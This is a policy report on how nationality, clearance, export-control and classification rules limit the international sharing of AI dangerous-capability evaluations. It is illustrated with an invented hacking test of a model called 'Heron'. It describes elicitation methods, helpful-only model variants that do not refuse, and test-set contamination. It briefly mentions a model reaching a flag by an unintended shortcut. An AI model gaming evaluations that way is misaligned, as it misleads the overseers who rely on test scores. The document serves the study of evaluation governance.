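# Nationality restrictions and the cross-border sharing of AI evaluation methods and results

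## What is there to share from an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments, companies and independent groups run these tests on the most advanced models, partly to find out whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. Such a finding matters in every country where people will use the model or be harmed by its misuse, but the evaluator may not be allowed to send it abroad. Three kinds of state restriction can prevent this: rules about nationality and security clearance, export controls, and classification. Their effect depends on what the evaluator wants to send, since "the results" can mean a single word or a working set of hacking tools.

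### Who runs the tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside Britain's science ministry with more than 100 technical staff, counts sharing findings with allies among its tasks. Its American counterpart is CAISI, a testing centre in the Commerce Department. By early November 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, short for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so foreign colleagues depend on private channels.

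Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government institutes, formed in 2024, that works on common testing practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the other eight members, which come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the makers of general-purpose models, and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has begun testing such models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access to Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills from the American company Anthropic, three months after selected partners did. ENISA is also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according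 to Gouin-Peyrot's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Developers also test their own models. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early case for dangerous-capability testing, argued that nothing could replace this internal work, because company staff know how the model was developed and have deeper access to it than outsiders. Independent groups evaluate models too. METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, has piloted risk assessments with five large American developers, partners with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office, so it already works across borders. Apollo Research, based in London, also tests models for developers. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), Apollo and AISI each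 had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### An invented hacking test

The following test is invented, but its parts follow the practice that the AI Security Institute (AISI) set out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025.

An American company has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it in six weeks. The company gives a US government institute pre-release access, and the institute sets out to measure how well Heron can hack. A colleague at Canada's institute wants to know what the Americans learn.

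The Americans write 40 tasks in a format called capture the flag. In each task, Heron has to break into a target computer system and retrieve a short string of text, the flag. A program can do the scoring because the string is either right or wrong. A language model by itself only produces text, so the engineers surround it with scaffolding, which is software that passes Heron's commands to a real machine, returns the output and helps Heron recover from errors. They also ask the company for a "helpful-only" version of Heron, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because a refusal would hide the skill they want to measure.

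The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The engineers rewrite the prompts, add tools and train Heron further on hacking problems. They do this on separate practice tasks, because tuning Heron on the 40 test tasks would inflate its score. Elicitation raises the number of test tasks Heron solves from 14 to 26, which is above the warning line of 20 that the institute had set in advance.

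### What the test yields

The least the Americans could send Canada is a pass/fail judgement that Heron crossed the line. The Canadians could not check this or use it to compare Heron with other models, but they could tell the people who defend Canadian networks to speed up repairs before the release date. An attacker would get almost nothing from it. Shevlane and colleagues still saw a hazard in bare results, and cited the observation that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. News of a new capability might prompt other states to build it. That is probably less of a worry for hacking, where several companies have already shown what models can do.

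Scores allow limited comparisons between models. If the 40 tasks are a fair sample of similar tasks, then 26 successes give a 95% confidence interval for Heron's true success rate of roughly 50% to 78%. Suppose the Canadians have tested another model on the same tasks and it solved 30. Its interval is about 60% to 86%, so these results don't establish that it is better at hacking than Heron. Canada's AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to report such intervals, along with the model version and settings (*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED). With enough scores, a foreign government can plan. In the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) tests of hacking ability, two recent open-weight models (models that anyone can download), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Defenders in any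 country can use that gap as a rough estimate of how long a skill takes to become freely available.

Sensitivity also depends on when results are shared. Competitors who learn of Heron's score before its release may rush their own models out and spend less time on safety, a danger that Shevlane and colleagues raised in 2023. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the two institutes might give the International Network. It places pre-release results among the most sensitive items if the institutes share them immediately, and in a middle group, to be decided case by case, if they wait until the model is out. Any ranking by sensitivity is therefore only approximate, since a one-word verdict on Heron today could harm its maker more than a full table of scores in two months.

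Full transcripts record every command Heron typed, every reply from the target machine and, if the company allows it, Heron's reasoning text. The Canadians could use them to see whether Heron failed a task because it lacked the skill, because it refused, or because the scaffolding broke. They might also catch Heron finding a flag by a shortcut the designers didn't intend, which would make the score too high. But a transcript of a successful attack is also a set of instructions for it. The reasoning text can also be commercially sensitive. Lucas Sato of METR said that the group's cuts from its public report on OpenAI's GPT-5 included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, but that the cuts did not alter METR's conclusions.

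If the Canadians had the task set itself (the 40 target systems and their solutions), they could repeat the whole test, run it on other models and repair weak tasks. The task set is therefore far more useful scientifically than the score, but it is also easy to ruin. Developers train models on enormous quantities of internet text, so if the tasks end up online, a later model may solve them from memory and score higher without being more skilled. Evaluators can plant marker strings in their files to help detect this, but ISED advises keeping a large proportion of the test set private. Attackers could also train a model of their own on the tasks.

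Evaluators have reason to keep tasks secret from the developer as well as from outsiders. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as steering-wheel position and speed, and ran the emission controls properly only during the test. An AI company would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is under way and controls the model throughout. Evaluators normally reach the model through the company's own servers, where the company could in principle record every question. For that reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set.

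The reasons for and against sharing are hardest to separate for the elicitation software. Some of it is harmless, such as Inspect, the general framework for running tests that AISI gives away. Thurnherr would share that sort of tool by default. The sensitive parts are the prompts, training data and tricks that raised Heron's score from 14 tasks to 26. If the Canadians had the 40 tasks but not these, they would get a score of 14, well under the warning line, and might tell their government that Heron was no great threat. But the same methods would also work for a criminal using Heron, and may well work on similar models that are already public. Shevlane and colleagues advised particular caution with techniques that had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.

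With access to Heron, the Canadians would not have to trust anyone else's test. Access does not have to include the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Charnock and colleagues describe a range, from "black-box" access, where the evaluator sends questions and reads answers, to "white-box" access, where the evaluator can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Each step toward white-box access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also adds risk. An evaluator who sees the probabilities the model assigns to each word can work out details of its design, and one with a helpful-only version has a hacking assistant that does not refuse. The version of Heron that the Americans trained further on hacking problems is more dangerous than anything the company plans to sell, so it needs stronger protection. Charnock and colleagues think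 companies can manage most of these risks with supervised interfaces, temporary accounts and logs of who did what.

### Openness as the starting point

The Canadian institute nonetheless starts from maximum transparency, since other researchers can find the flaws in a test only if they know how it worked. Thurnherr adds that sharing helps institutes with small staffs avoid doing the same work twice, and that developers face fewer conflicting demands if governments test in similar ways. She concedes that some duplication is healthy, because nobody will notice the flaws in a method that everybody has adopted. Sharing a secret more widely also makes it more likely to leak, and a company that blames an institute for a leak may stop cooperating.

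ISED's answer is to share different amounts of detail with different readers. The public gets a description that is no use to an attacker. Developers get the details of their model's weaknesses so that they can fix them. Trusted bodies, which for ISED include the members of the International Network, can receive even methods for defeating a model's safeguards, over secure channels. Access depends on the recipient's role and trustworthiness, so a Canadian official and an American one would be treated alike, though the law may require treating them differently.

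### State secrecy and company secrecy

Nationality and clearance rules determine who may work on Heron's test or read its output, based on citizenship or security clearance, the official approval that follows vetting. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information go to a foreign country or person. Under the American doctrine of "deemed export", showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the same office counts as sending it to that colleague's home country. Classification restricts information to people with a clearance and a need to know. A developer's confidentiality contract is a private promise that an evaluator makes in exchange for access. The company can release the evaluator from that promise, but it cannot waive an export rule or declassify a document. The state may not care about facts that the company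 guards closely, such as how much computing power it used for training.

Breaking export or classification law can be a crime, while breaking the contract may lead to a lawsuit. Losing future access is probably a stronger deterrent than being sued, because testing depends largely on voluntary agreements and, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, a developer who dislikes the terms can withdraw.

Companies can withhold much of the evidence from an evaluation even without state restrictions. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had kept the right to disclose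 that material had been removed and whether its findings relied on that material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a few weeks earlier, explained the company's general position that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

The two kinds of secrecy can look much the same from the inside. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it gives each main developer and each pre-release test a code name and keeps lists of who needs to know. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts its information into six levels and tells only the researchers directly involved which company's unreleased model they are testing. A Canadian whose request goes unanswered may be unable to tell whether a law or a contract is the reason.

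Several restrictions will often apply to the same document, because they attach to different things. For example, one page of Heron's transcripts shows the model breaking into a simulated power-station network. The task's designer borrowed the weak point from a classified intelligence report. The commands may count as technical information that needs an export licence. Heron's reasoning text falls under the company's contract, and the reader in Ottawa is a foreign national without an American clearance. Permission from the company would remove only the contractual restriction. Cutting out the borrowed weak point might deal with the classification, but it would make the page useless for repeating the test.

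Something similar happened on a larger scale with Mythos 5. Tweakers' *Europese cyberwaakhond kan Mythos 5 na maanden vertraging testen* reports that Anthropic and the US government had both restricted access to Mythos before ENISA's testers got in, so ENISA needed approval from both.

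## Who is allowed to work as an evaluator?

The elicitation that raised Heron's score from 14 tasks to 26 is partly a craft that engineers learn by working beside people who already have it. They take it with them when they change jobs or go home, so an institute that hires foreigners spreads its methods to other countries even if it shares no documents. The British, American and European institutes have quite different rules about who can work for them.

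### London, Washington and Brussels

The British institute, AISI, is the most open of the three. It can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to UK AISI's *Careers* page. Policy and operations staff need Commonwealth citizenship, permanent residence, the settled status that Britain gave EU citizens after Brexit, or some other ground that the civil service accepts. A Japanese policy analyst applying from Tokyo, for example, probably wouldn't qualify. The most likely reason for the looser rule on technical roles is that good AI engineers are scarce.

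Security vetting rules out further candidates, though not every role needs it. The Counter Terrorism Check and the level called Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting, the highest level, usually requires ten or more. Vetters must be able to check a candidate's past, and British records cover only the candidate's time in Britain.

UK AISI sets fairly light requirements for its hacking testers, whose team tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release. *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* invites applicants of any nationality and asks for a criminal record check and the government's baseline clearance, with a strong preference for people who could pass the Counter Terrorism Check. By contrast, UK AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* requires Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed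 Vetting, for a job that consists largely of forecasting AI progress and briefing decision makers. The clearance a post needs probably depends more on which government papers the person will read than on how dangerous the tests are.

The strictest British case is a chemical and biological post at UK AISI, whose holder would help define which AI abilities signal a higher risk and would scrutinise developers' own safety assessments. The *Research Scientist* advert required candidates to hold Developed Vetting or be able to obtain it, and described that level of clearance as "largely restricted to UK nationals". This was an exception to the institute's general openness to other nationalities.

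The American centre, CAISSI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency, and employs only US citizens, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. The rule also covers unclassified work. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for a scientist to improve evaluation methods, required citizenship even though the team's output includes public guidelines and research papers. A 1976 executive order generally reserves career posts in the federal civil service for citizens and nationals, so the restriction is not specific to AI.

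Some of the centre's posts have much stricter requirements. CAISI, as the centre was then called, advertised for a specialist in offensive hacking who already held a TS/SCI clearance (top secret plus access to specially protected intelligence), because the duties required "immediate access to classified intelligence". CAISI's *Biologist Lead Large Language Model Chemical Biological Security Evaluations* set the same condition. CAISI did not ask for an existing clearance when it advertised for someone to evaluate specialised biological models, such as those that design molecules, or for a researcher to study AI in everyday use. The two biology posts differ in seniority as well as subject, so rank may partly explain the difference.

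CAISI's notices required applicants to already hold a security clearance, while AISI's chemical and biological advert was open to people who could obtain one later. Americans cannot apply for a clearance on their own; an employer has to sponsor them. CAISI was therefore recruiting mainly from people who had worked for the government, the armed forces or their contractors. An American university virologist with a clean record but no clearance would not have qualified. At the end of September 2026, none of CAISI's six teams was hiring.

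The EU's AI Office also requires citizenship, but accepts citizens of any of the 27 EU countries. The office's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists about 40 contract posts expected in 2027 for enforcing the EU's AI law, including posts for model evaluators and specialists in weapons and hacking risks. Applicants must also supply character references and know two EU languages. The eligibility conditions do not include a security clearance, even for the specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In 2024, the office also sought an EU citizen as its chief scientific adviser on testing general-purpose models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024).

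The EU AI Office has had trouble filling its posts, though pay is probably a bigger obstacle than nationality rules. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in recent adverts, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn seven figures. Friederike Grosse-Holz, an early recruit to the office's safety unit, came from AISI. Moves like hers are one way methods spread between institutes, but under the 2026 conditions a British colleague without EU citizenship could not make the same move.

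### Working in a mixed team

Under AISI's rules, people with different permissions can work on the same team. Suppose its hacking team were testing Heron. An engineer with only the baseline clearance could build a target system with publicly known flaws, run the model against it and read the transcripts. A colleague with a higher clearance might know from intelligence reports that a hostile state favours a certain kind of flaw. The colleague could ask for a task with a similar flaw but could not explain why, and the engineer would have no way to judge whether the finished task was realistic.

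CAISI divides the work in much the same way in its notices. The cleared hacking specialist makes sure that test scenarios reflect what real adversaries do, and later turns the results into briefings for security officials. The evaluator of biological models, who needs no existing clearance, assembles test data, writes software and works out how uncertain the results are. So people with clearances choose what a test should imitate and explain the results to the government, while others can do much of the scientific work in between.

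This arrangement lets an institute use more skilled people than it could get security clearances for, but mistakes can go unnoticed because the work is split between two groups. An intelligence specialist may not notice that broken scaffolding lowered a score, and the engineer who would notice may not see the final briefing.

The problem is worst in chemical and biological work. The American lead and the British researcher both had to come from small pools, and the people able to check their work come from the same pools. A Canadian biologist who could spot a flaw in the American tests cannot take a job at CAISI, and would have been unlikely to qualify for the British post without a decade in Britain. Missing a dangerous ability could do more harm here than almost anywhere else in AI testing, yet fewer people can catch the error.

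### Independent groups and private employers

Civil service hiring rules do not apply to METR or Apollo, but a government can still limit who works on their evaluations by restricting whom a developer may give access to its models. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before providing its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Under that order, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a foreign employee of METR, or a British employee of Apollo, test these models.

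Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it blocked everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later, the department allowed access for a list of trusted organisations, including their foreign staff (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). Until the department lifted the controls altogether a few days later, a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed company but not at an unlisted evaluator. Neither METR nor Apollo appears to have said publicly whether the order interrupted its work. Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June, but the order ended that offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

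A private evaluator could not lawfully avoid such trouble by copying CAISSI and hiring only citizens. The US Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with four or more staff to prefer citizens over refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Export law does not generally justify this preference, because it treats those groups as "US persons", who need no licence. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also prohibits discrimination by national origin at employers with 15 or more staff, except in jobs that require a federal clearance. Of these two employment laws, only Title VII protects researchers on temporary work visas. In Britain, where Apollo is based, the Equality Act counts nationality as part of race but permits proportionate measures for national security.

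An employer can still bar someone from a task if the law requires a licence for it. But the employer has to consider the specific task and person, which is roughly what critics of citizenship rules want governments to do.

### Why ask about citizenship?

Most of the American argument about this has concerned the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, which were also the subject of the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Senate Hearing 119-45*. In January 2026 eleven senators urged the department to ban Chinese citizens from the laboratories. According to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026), they argued that vetting is not enough because China's security laws oblige its citizens to help the intelligence services. Someone who passes every check honestly may still be threatened later.

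Lohn (2026) testified to a US commission on China that the Chinese Communist Party had brought AI researchers to China with rewards, through the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and with coercion, through a campaign called Operation Fox Hunt.

But the pressure often works through relatives, and citizenship doesn't reliably show where someone's relatives live. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family has emigrated, yet a citizenship rule admits only the American. The senators' reasoning also applies only to countries that coerce their citizens abroad, so it doesn't justify CAISSI's equally strict exclusion of Canadians.

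Divided loyalty is a better argument against hiring citizens of allied countries. A Canadian working at the American institute might feel bound to warn Ottawa about Heron before the Americans decided to. No hostile state would gain from that, but the company that supplied Heron would call it a leak. American citizens leak too, and confidentiality agreements also bind foreigners. Whether foreign evaluators are more likely to break them is an empirical question, and the senators' argument about Chinese law isn't relevant to it.

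The practical argument for nationality rules is that checking a passport takes minutes, while investigating a person's life takes trained staff and a lot of time. C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is turning to AI to vet the professors it funds after a watchdog criticised its understaffing. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for security clearances, says in the article that such tools only support human analysts, who have to judge context and intent.

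Simple citizenship rules can exclude many skilled researchers. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A citizenship rule excludes a smaller share, since some have naturalised and others are Americans who studied abroad, but the loss is still large. The Federation of American Scientists, writing about research grants, argues that excluding researchers makes hostile states more likely to acquire both them and their ideas. Lohn likewise thinks that American policies that repelled foreign talent helped China's recruiters. The White House has moved some way towards this view. In its August 2026 science strategy, it promises to attract and keep global talent in fields critical to national security. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) contrasts this promise with the previous year's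 warning that such talent "undercuts American workers".

### Vetting one person at a time

Khawam and Schnabel make the fullest case for the alternative in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026). Their scheme is for AI companies, but much of it would suit an evaluator. The depth of vetting would depend on how much harm a person's access could do. For most employees, the company would check only immigration status and government watch lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models, or runs hacking or weapons evaluations, would face a review of "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with their nationals. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would go through something close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous monitoring. The company would also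 log what people ask its models and what they get back.

The review of contacts may be less individual than it looks. Nearly every Chinese researcher abroad has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, including their parents. If reviewers treat that as a warning sign, the review will come close to a nationality bar while taking much more work. The scheme can do better only if reviewers distinguish a weekly call home from a relationship that someone could exploit, and such judgements have gone badly wrong before. Under the China Initiative, the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges.

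NIST has had difficulty keeping the two approaches apart. It hosts foreign researchers as associates, and *Research Security*, a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), covers the information NIST uses to assess each one and the precautions it takes. According to Boulder Reporting Lab, a local news outlet, a risk matrix that NIST added in 2025 treats research or affiliations with universities or military bodies in seven countries, including China and Russia, as high-risk indicators. A test like this will flag far more Chinese applicants than French ones, even if a Chinese degree isn't proof of anything.

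In early 2026, researchers heard that NIST would limit all non-citizens to three years there, including time already served. A laboratory director confirmed the policy at a staff meeting, according to several researchers cited in Physics Today's *NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens* (2026). Boulder Reporting Lab reported that a 6 March email to staff denied that any ban or time limit existed. By then some scientists were already looking for work elsewhere, so an unwritten rule, which staff cannot appeal, can drive people away as effectively as a written one.

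Companies that try to vet properly face another obstacle in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. If an employer there commissions an outside investigation of a candidate, state law entitles the candidate to ask for the findings. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive material and send the company only a recommendation, an idea that a June 2026 presidential memorandum on helping AI companies with vetting might support. This would protect the sources, but a rejected researcher would be unable to correct a mistake, since even the employer wouldn't know the reason.

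Khawam and Schnabel's scheme has one nationality limit that vetting cannot remove. US arms-export rules set a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, and a company cannot always predict whether a model's answer will contain information those rules cover. Khawam and Schnabel therefore expect companies to exclude Chinese nationals from some tests designed to draw out weapons-related answers, while letting them use the models for other work.

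## When does sharing an evaluation count as an export?

Citizenship also matters in export law, but export law restricts only some kinds of information, and much of what an AI evaluation produces is not among them. The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover ordinary commercial items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and military information.

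### Working through the American rules

An evaluator who wants to share a file first has to determine whether it is "subject to the EAR". Most software and technical information in the United States is, unless it is already public. BIS points out that this doesn't by itself mean a licence is needed. An item usually needs one only if it is on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive goods, software and know-how. BIS labels everything else EAR99, and these items can go to most countries without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries and blacklisted organisations.

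BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines "technology", the list's word for know-how, as information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item, in any form, including conversation. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending technology or software out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is called a deemed export. Releasing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people can't easily read, is not a deemed export. A foreign colleague in Washington may therefore run a program that would need a licence to leave the country.

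Under *§ 734.15*, a regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile, a "release" happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or learns it in an oral or written exchange. Glimpsing a colleague's screen isn't enough unless the screen reveals the technology. Using a password to open a protected file for someone needs the same permission as sending them the contents.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or someone granted refugee status or asylum. Foreign companies and governments also count. Under these rules, a Canadian with a green card can therefore see whatever an American colleague can, but emailing it to Ottawa is still an export.

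ITAR is much stricter than the EAR for people who have held more than one nationality. Suppose a hacking specialist grew up as a Chinese citizen, later became a Canadian citizen, and now works in California on a temporary visa. Under the EAR, only the latest citizenship or permanent residency counts, so the specialist is treated as Canadian. Under ITAR, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship. A release to this specialist is therefore also an export to China, and the policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals applies.

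Even if an item is on the list, an exception may remove the need for a licence. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) list exports by a US agency, or on its behalf, among those that need no licence. This exception has conditions, but it covers official business and authorised programmes with foreign governments. It is important in the Heron example because the testers work for the US government. Ordinary export law therefore probably does little to stop an American government institute from helping a Canadian one. It matters much more to private evaluators and model developers.

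### Published work and fundamental research

Published information is outside the EAR. According to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a website or at an open conference. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author sends to foreign co-authors or journal editors, as long as the author intends to make it public if it is accepted.

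This gives evaluators an odd incentive to publish. An evaluator who needs a licence to send a sensitive file to one trusted laboratory abroad can generally avoid the requirement by posting the file publicly, which is far more dangerous. ITAR is stricter. Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* explains that putting military technical data online does not free it from ITAR's controls unless the publisher uses an approved route or has the State Department's permission.

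The rules also exclude fundamental research, which protects results before they are published. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Research done under a confidentiality contract with an AI company can easily fail that last condition.

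A contract can let a sponsor check that a draft doesn't accidentally reveal secrets the sponsor supplied, and the exclusion still applies. Anthropic's cuts to METR's October 2026 report probably come close to this kind of review, since they seem to have concerned the company's own evidence. But METR is funded by donations, and it is unclear whether a company that provides only access counts as a "sponsor". If a contract let the company block publication for any reason, or cut the evaluator's own methods because they might help a rival, the researchers would no longer be free to publish, and the exclusion would not apply until the restriction ended.

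Evaluators also lose the exclusion when they decide to keep a set of tasks private, as the Canadian guidance advises, and the tasks then become subject to the EAR.

Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory, tells its scientists that they also forfeit the exclusion if they accept citizenship restrictions on the research team. CAISSI's citizenship rule probably doesn't have this effect, because it is a general civil service rule rather than a security condition on a project.

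The exclusion covers only what the research produces. If a company gives an evaluator controlled technology in confidence, that technology stays controlled, however open the resulting paper is. An evaluator who loses the exclusion has to check the list, but does not necessarily need a licence.

### Hacking tools

The list's hacking entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export control lists and write them into their own laws. In 2013 the group added controls on tools for "intrusion software". When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, it received more than 300 public comments, many warning that the rule would obstruct legitimate security work, according to Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. Security researchers regularly send one another details of flaws so that they can be fixed, and requiring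 a licence for each message would have been unreasonable. The United States renegotiated the controls in 2016 and 2017. BIS issued an interim rule in October 2021 and brought the revised version into force only in 2022.

Intrusion software is software designed to evade monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside. The control list covers software specially designed to generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and technology for developing intrusion software. It does not cover intrusion software itself, and exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw, are normally EAR99. A finished exploit can therefore be easier to export than an explanation of how to write one. However, BIS warns that a military exploit for offensive use may fall under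 ITAR.

The 2017 changes exempted two activities from the technology control. One is "vulnerability disclosure", discussing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, to get it fixed. The other is "cyber incident response", exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it. Suppose Heron found an unknown flaw in software that a Canadian power company uses. The evaluators could explain it in full to the company's security staff. If they sent the same explanation to Canada's AI institute to help it design better tests, the exemption probably wouldn't apply, because the institute isn't responsible for fixing the flaw.

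Sharing an evaluation might not require a licence, because the US License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) lets exporters send listed hacking items to most recipients in most countries without one. Its strictest limits, in eCFR's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, concern governments. A "government end user" can be an international organisation or a state research institute, so the members of the International Network almost certainly count as government end users. ACE is open to governments outside Country Group D, a set of countries that raise concerns about security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes. Group D includes China and Russia but not Canada or Britain.

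The restricted group also includes a few friendly countries. Barker, Rhee and Schmitt (2022) name Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan as places where special provisions apply to some government users, such as national incident-response teams. An American company could send a listed tool to a government laboratory in Paris without a licence under ACE, but would probably need one to send it to a new AI institute in Cyprus, although France and Cyprus are both in the EU.

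The ACE licence exception permits deemed exports to people from most Group D countries, including China, unless they act for their government. A Chinese engineer at a private American evaluator can therefore work on listed hacking tools without a licence, but an Iranian colleague would need one.

ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission. Testing Heron on the institute's own machines is fine. But AI institutes also work with intelligence agencies, and if the Americans had reason to think the Canadians would pass a hacking method to spies who break into foreign networks, ACE would not cover the export.

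### Heron's results, item by item

Suppose an American nonprofit ran the Heron test under a contract with the company so strict that the work loses the fundamental research exclusion. The nonprofit wants to share everything with Canada's institute.

The pass/fail judgement and the scores need no licence. *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research*, a guide from Florida International University, states that, in general, non-technical information is free of export control even when it is highly confidential. Scores are slightly more technical than a pass/fail judgement, but nobody can build or operate a hacking tool from knowing that Heron solved 26 out of 40 tasks.

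The transcripts are harder to classify. The commands Heron typed and the exploits it wrote are mostly EAR99, but a long passage in which Heron works out how to evade a particular defence could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Much depends on the task. If Heron found the flag by reading a password left in a file, it defeated no protection, and the transcript is probably unlisted. Even in the harder cases, ACE should cover sharing the transcript with Canada.

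Most of the task set is unlisted because it is ordinary software with deliberate mistakes in it. The solutions are mostly exploits, so they are unlisted too, but written notes that teach someone how to build an exploit might be listed. ACE again makes this a small problem for Canada.

The elicitation software is the most likely of these to be on the list. AISI's Inspect framework is public and therefore outside the EAR, but scaffolding designed to let Heron write exploits and deliver them to a target closely resembles software for generating and delivering intrusion software. The evaluator could argue that the scaffolding exists to measure a model and will pass along any command. BIS wrote its guidance before AI agents could do this work, so the guidance doesn't settle the question. If the tool encrypts its traffic, separate encryption rules may govern it instead.

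The same reasoning could extend to the version of Heron that the engineers trained further on hacking problems. Because it was modified to write working exploits, it is arguably "software" modified to generate intrusion software, which would put its weights on the list. The argument is much weaker for the ordinary Heron, which can write exploits but can also do many unrelated tasks. ACE would again remove the need for a licence to share the weights with an ally. Their being on the list would matter more if a recipient wanted to pass them on.

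Finally, the nonprofit could let the Canadians query Heron over the internet. On the traditional view, this is not an export. BIS told security professionals that they may run a hacking tool from an American server for an overseas client without triggering a licence requirement, because the tool never leaves the country. In the same guidance, BIS adds that the EAR do not control services.

The ordinary export rules rarely prevent any of this sharing with a close ally, and the company's contract is more likely to. But the nonprofit still has to be sure the sharing is allowed, and a small organisation without an export lawyer may decide it is safest to send only the scores.

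### A set of biology questions

This question is harder to answer for biology evaluations. Suppose the nonprofit also asks virologists to write 200 questions about growing dangerous viruses, with model answers, to see how useful Heron would be to an amateur. Answers from textbooks are published information, so export controls don't apply to them. But Heron may have memorised published answers, so the best questions are about tricks that virologists know from experience and have never written down. The answers to those questions are also the most likely to count as technology for producing a virus on the control list.

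The regulations do not specify how much know-how can be shared before it counts as an export. The temperature for growing a virus is surely trivial by itself, but fifty answers about the same virus could add up to something close to a laboratory protocol, even if none of them is very useful alone.

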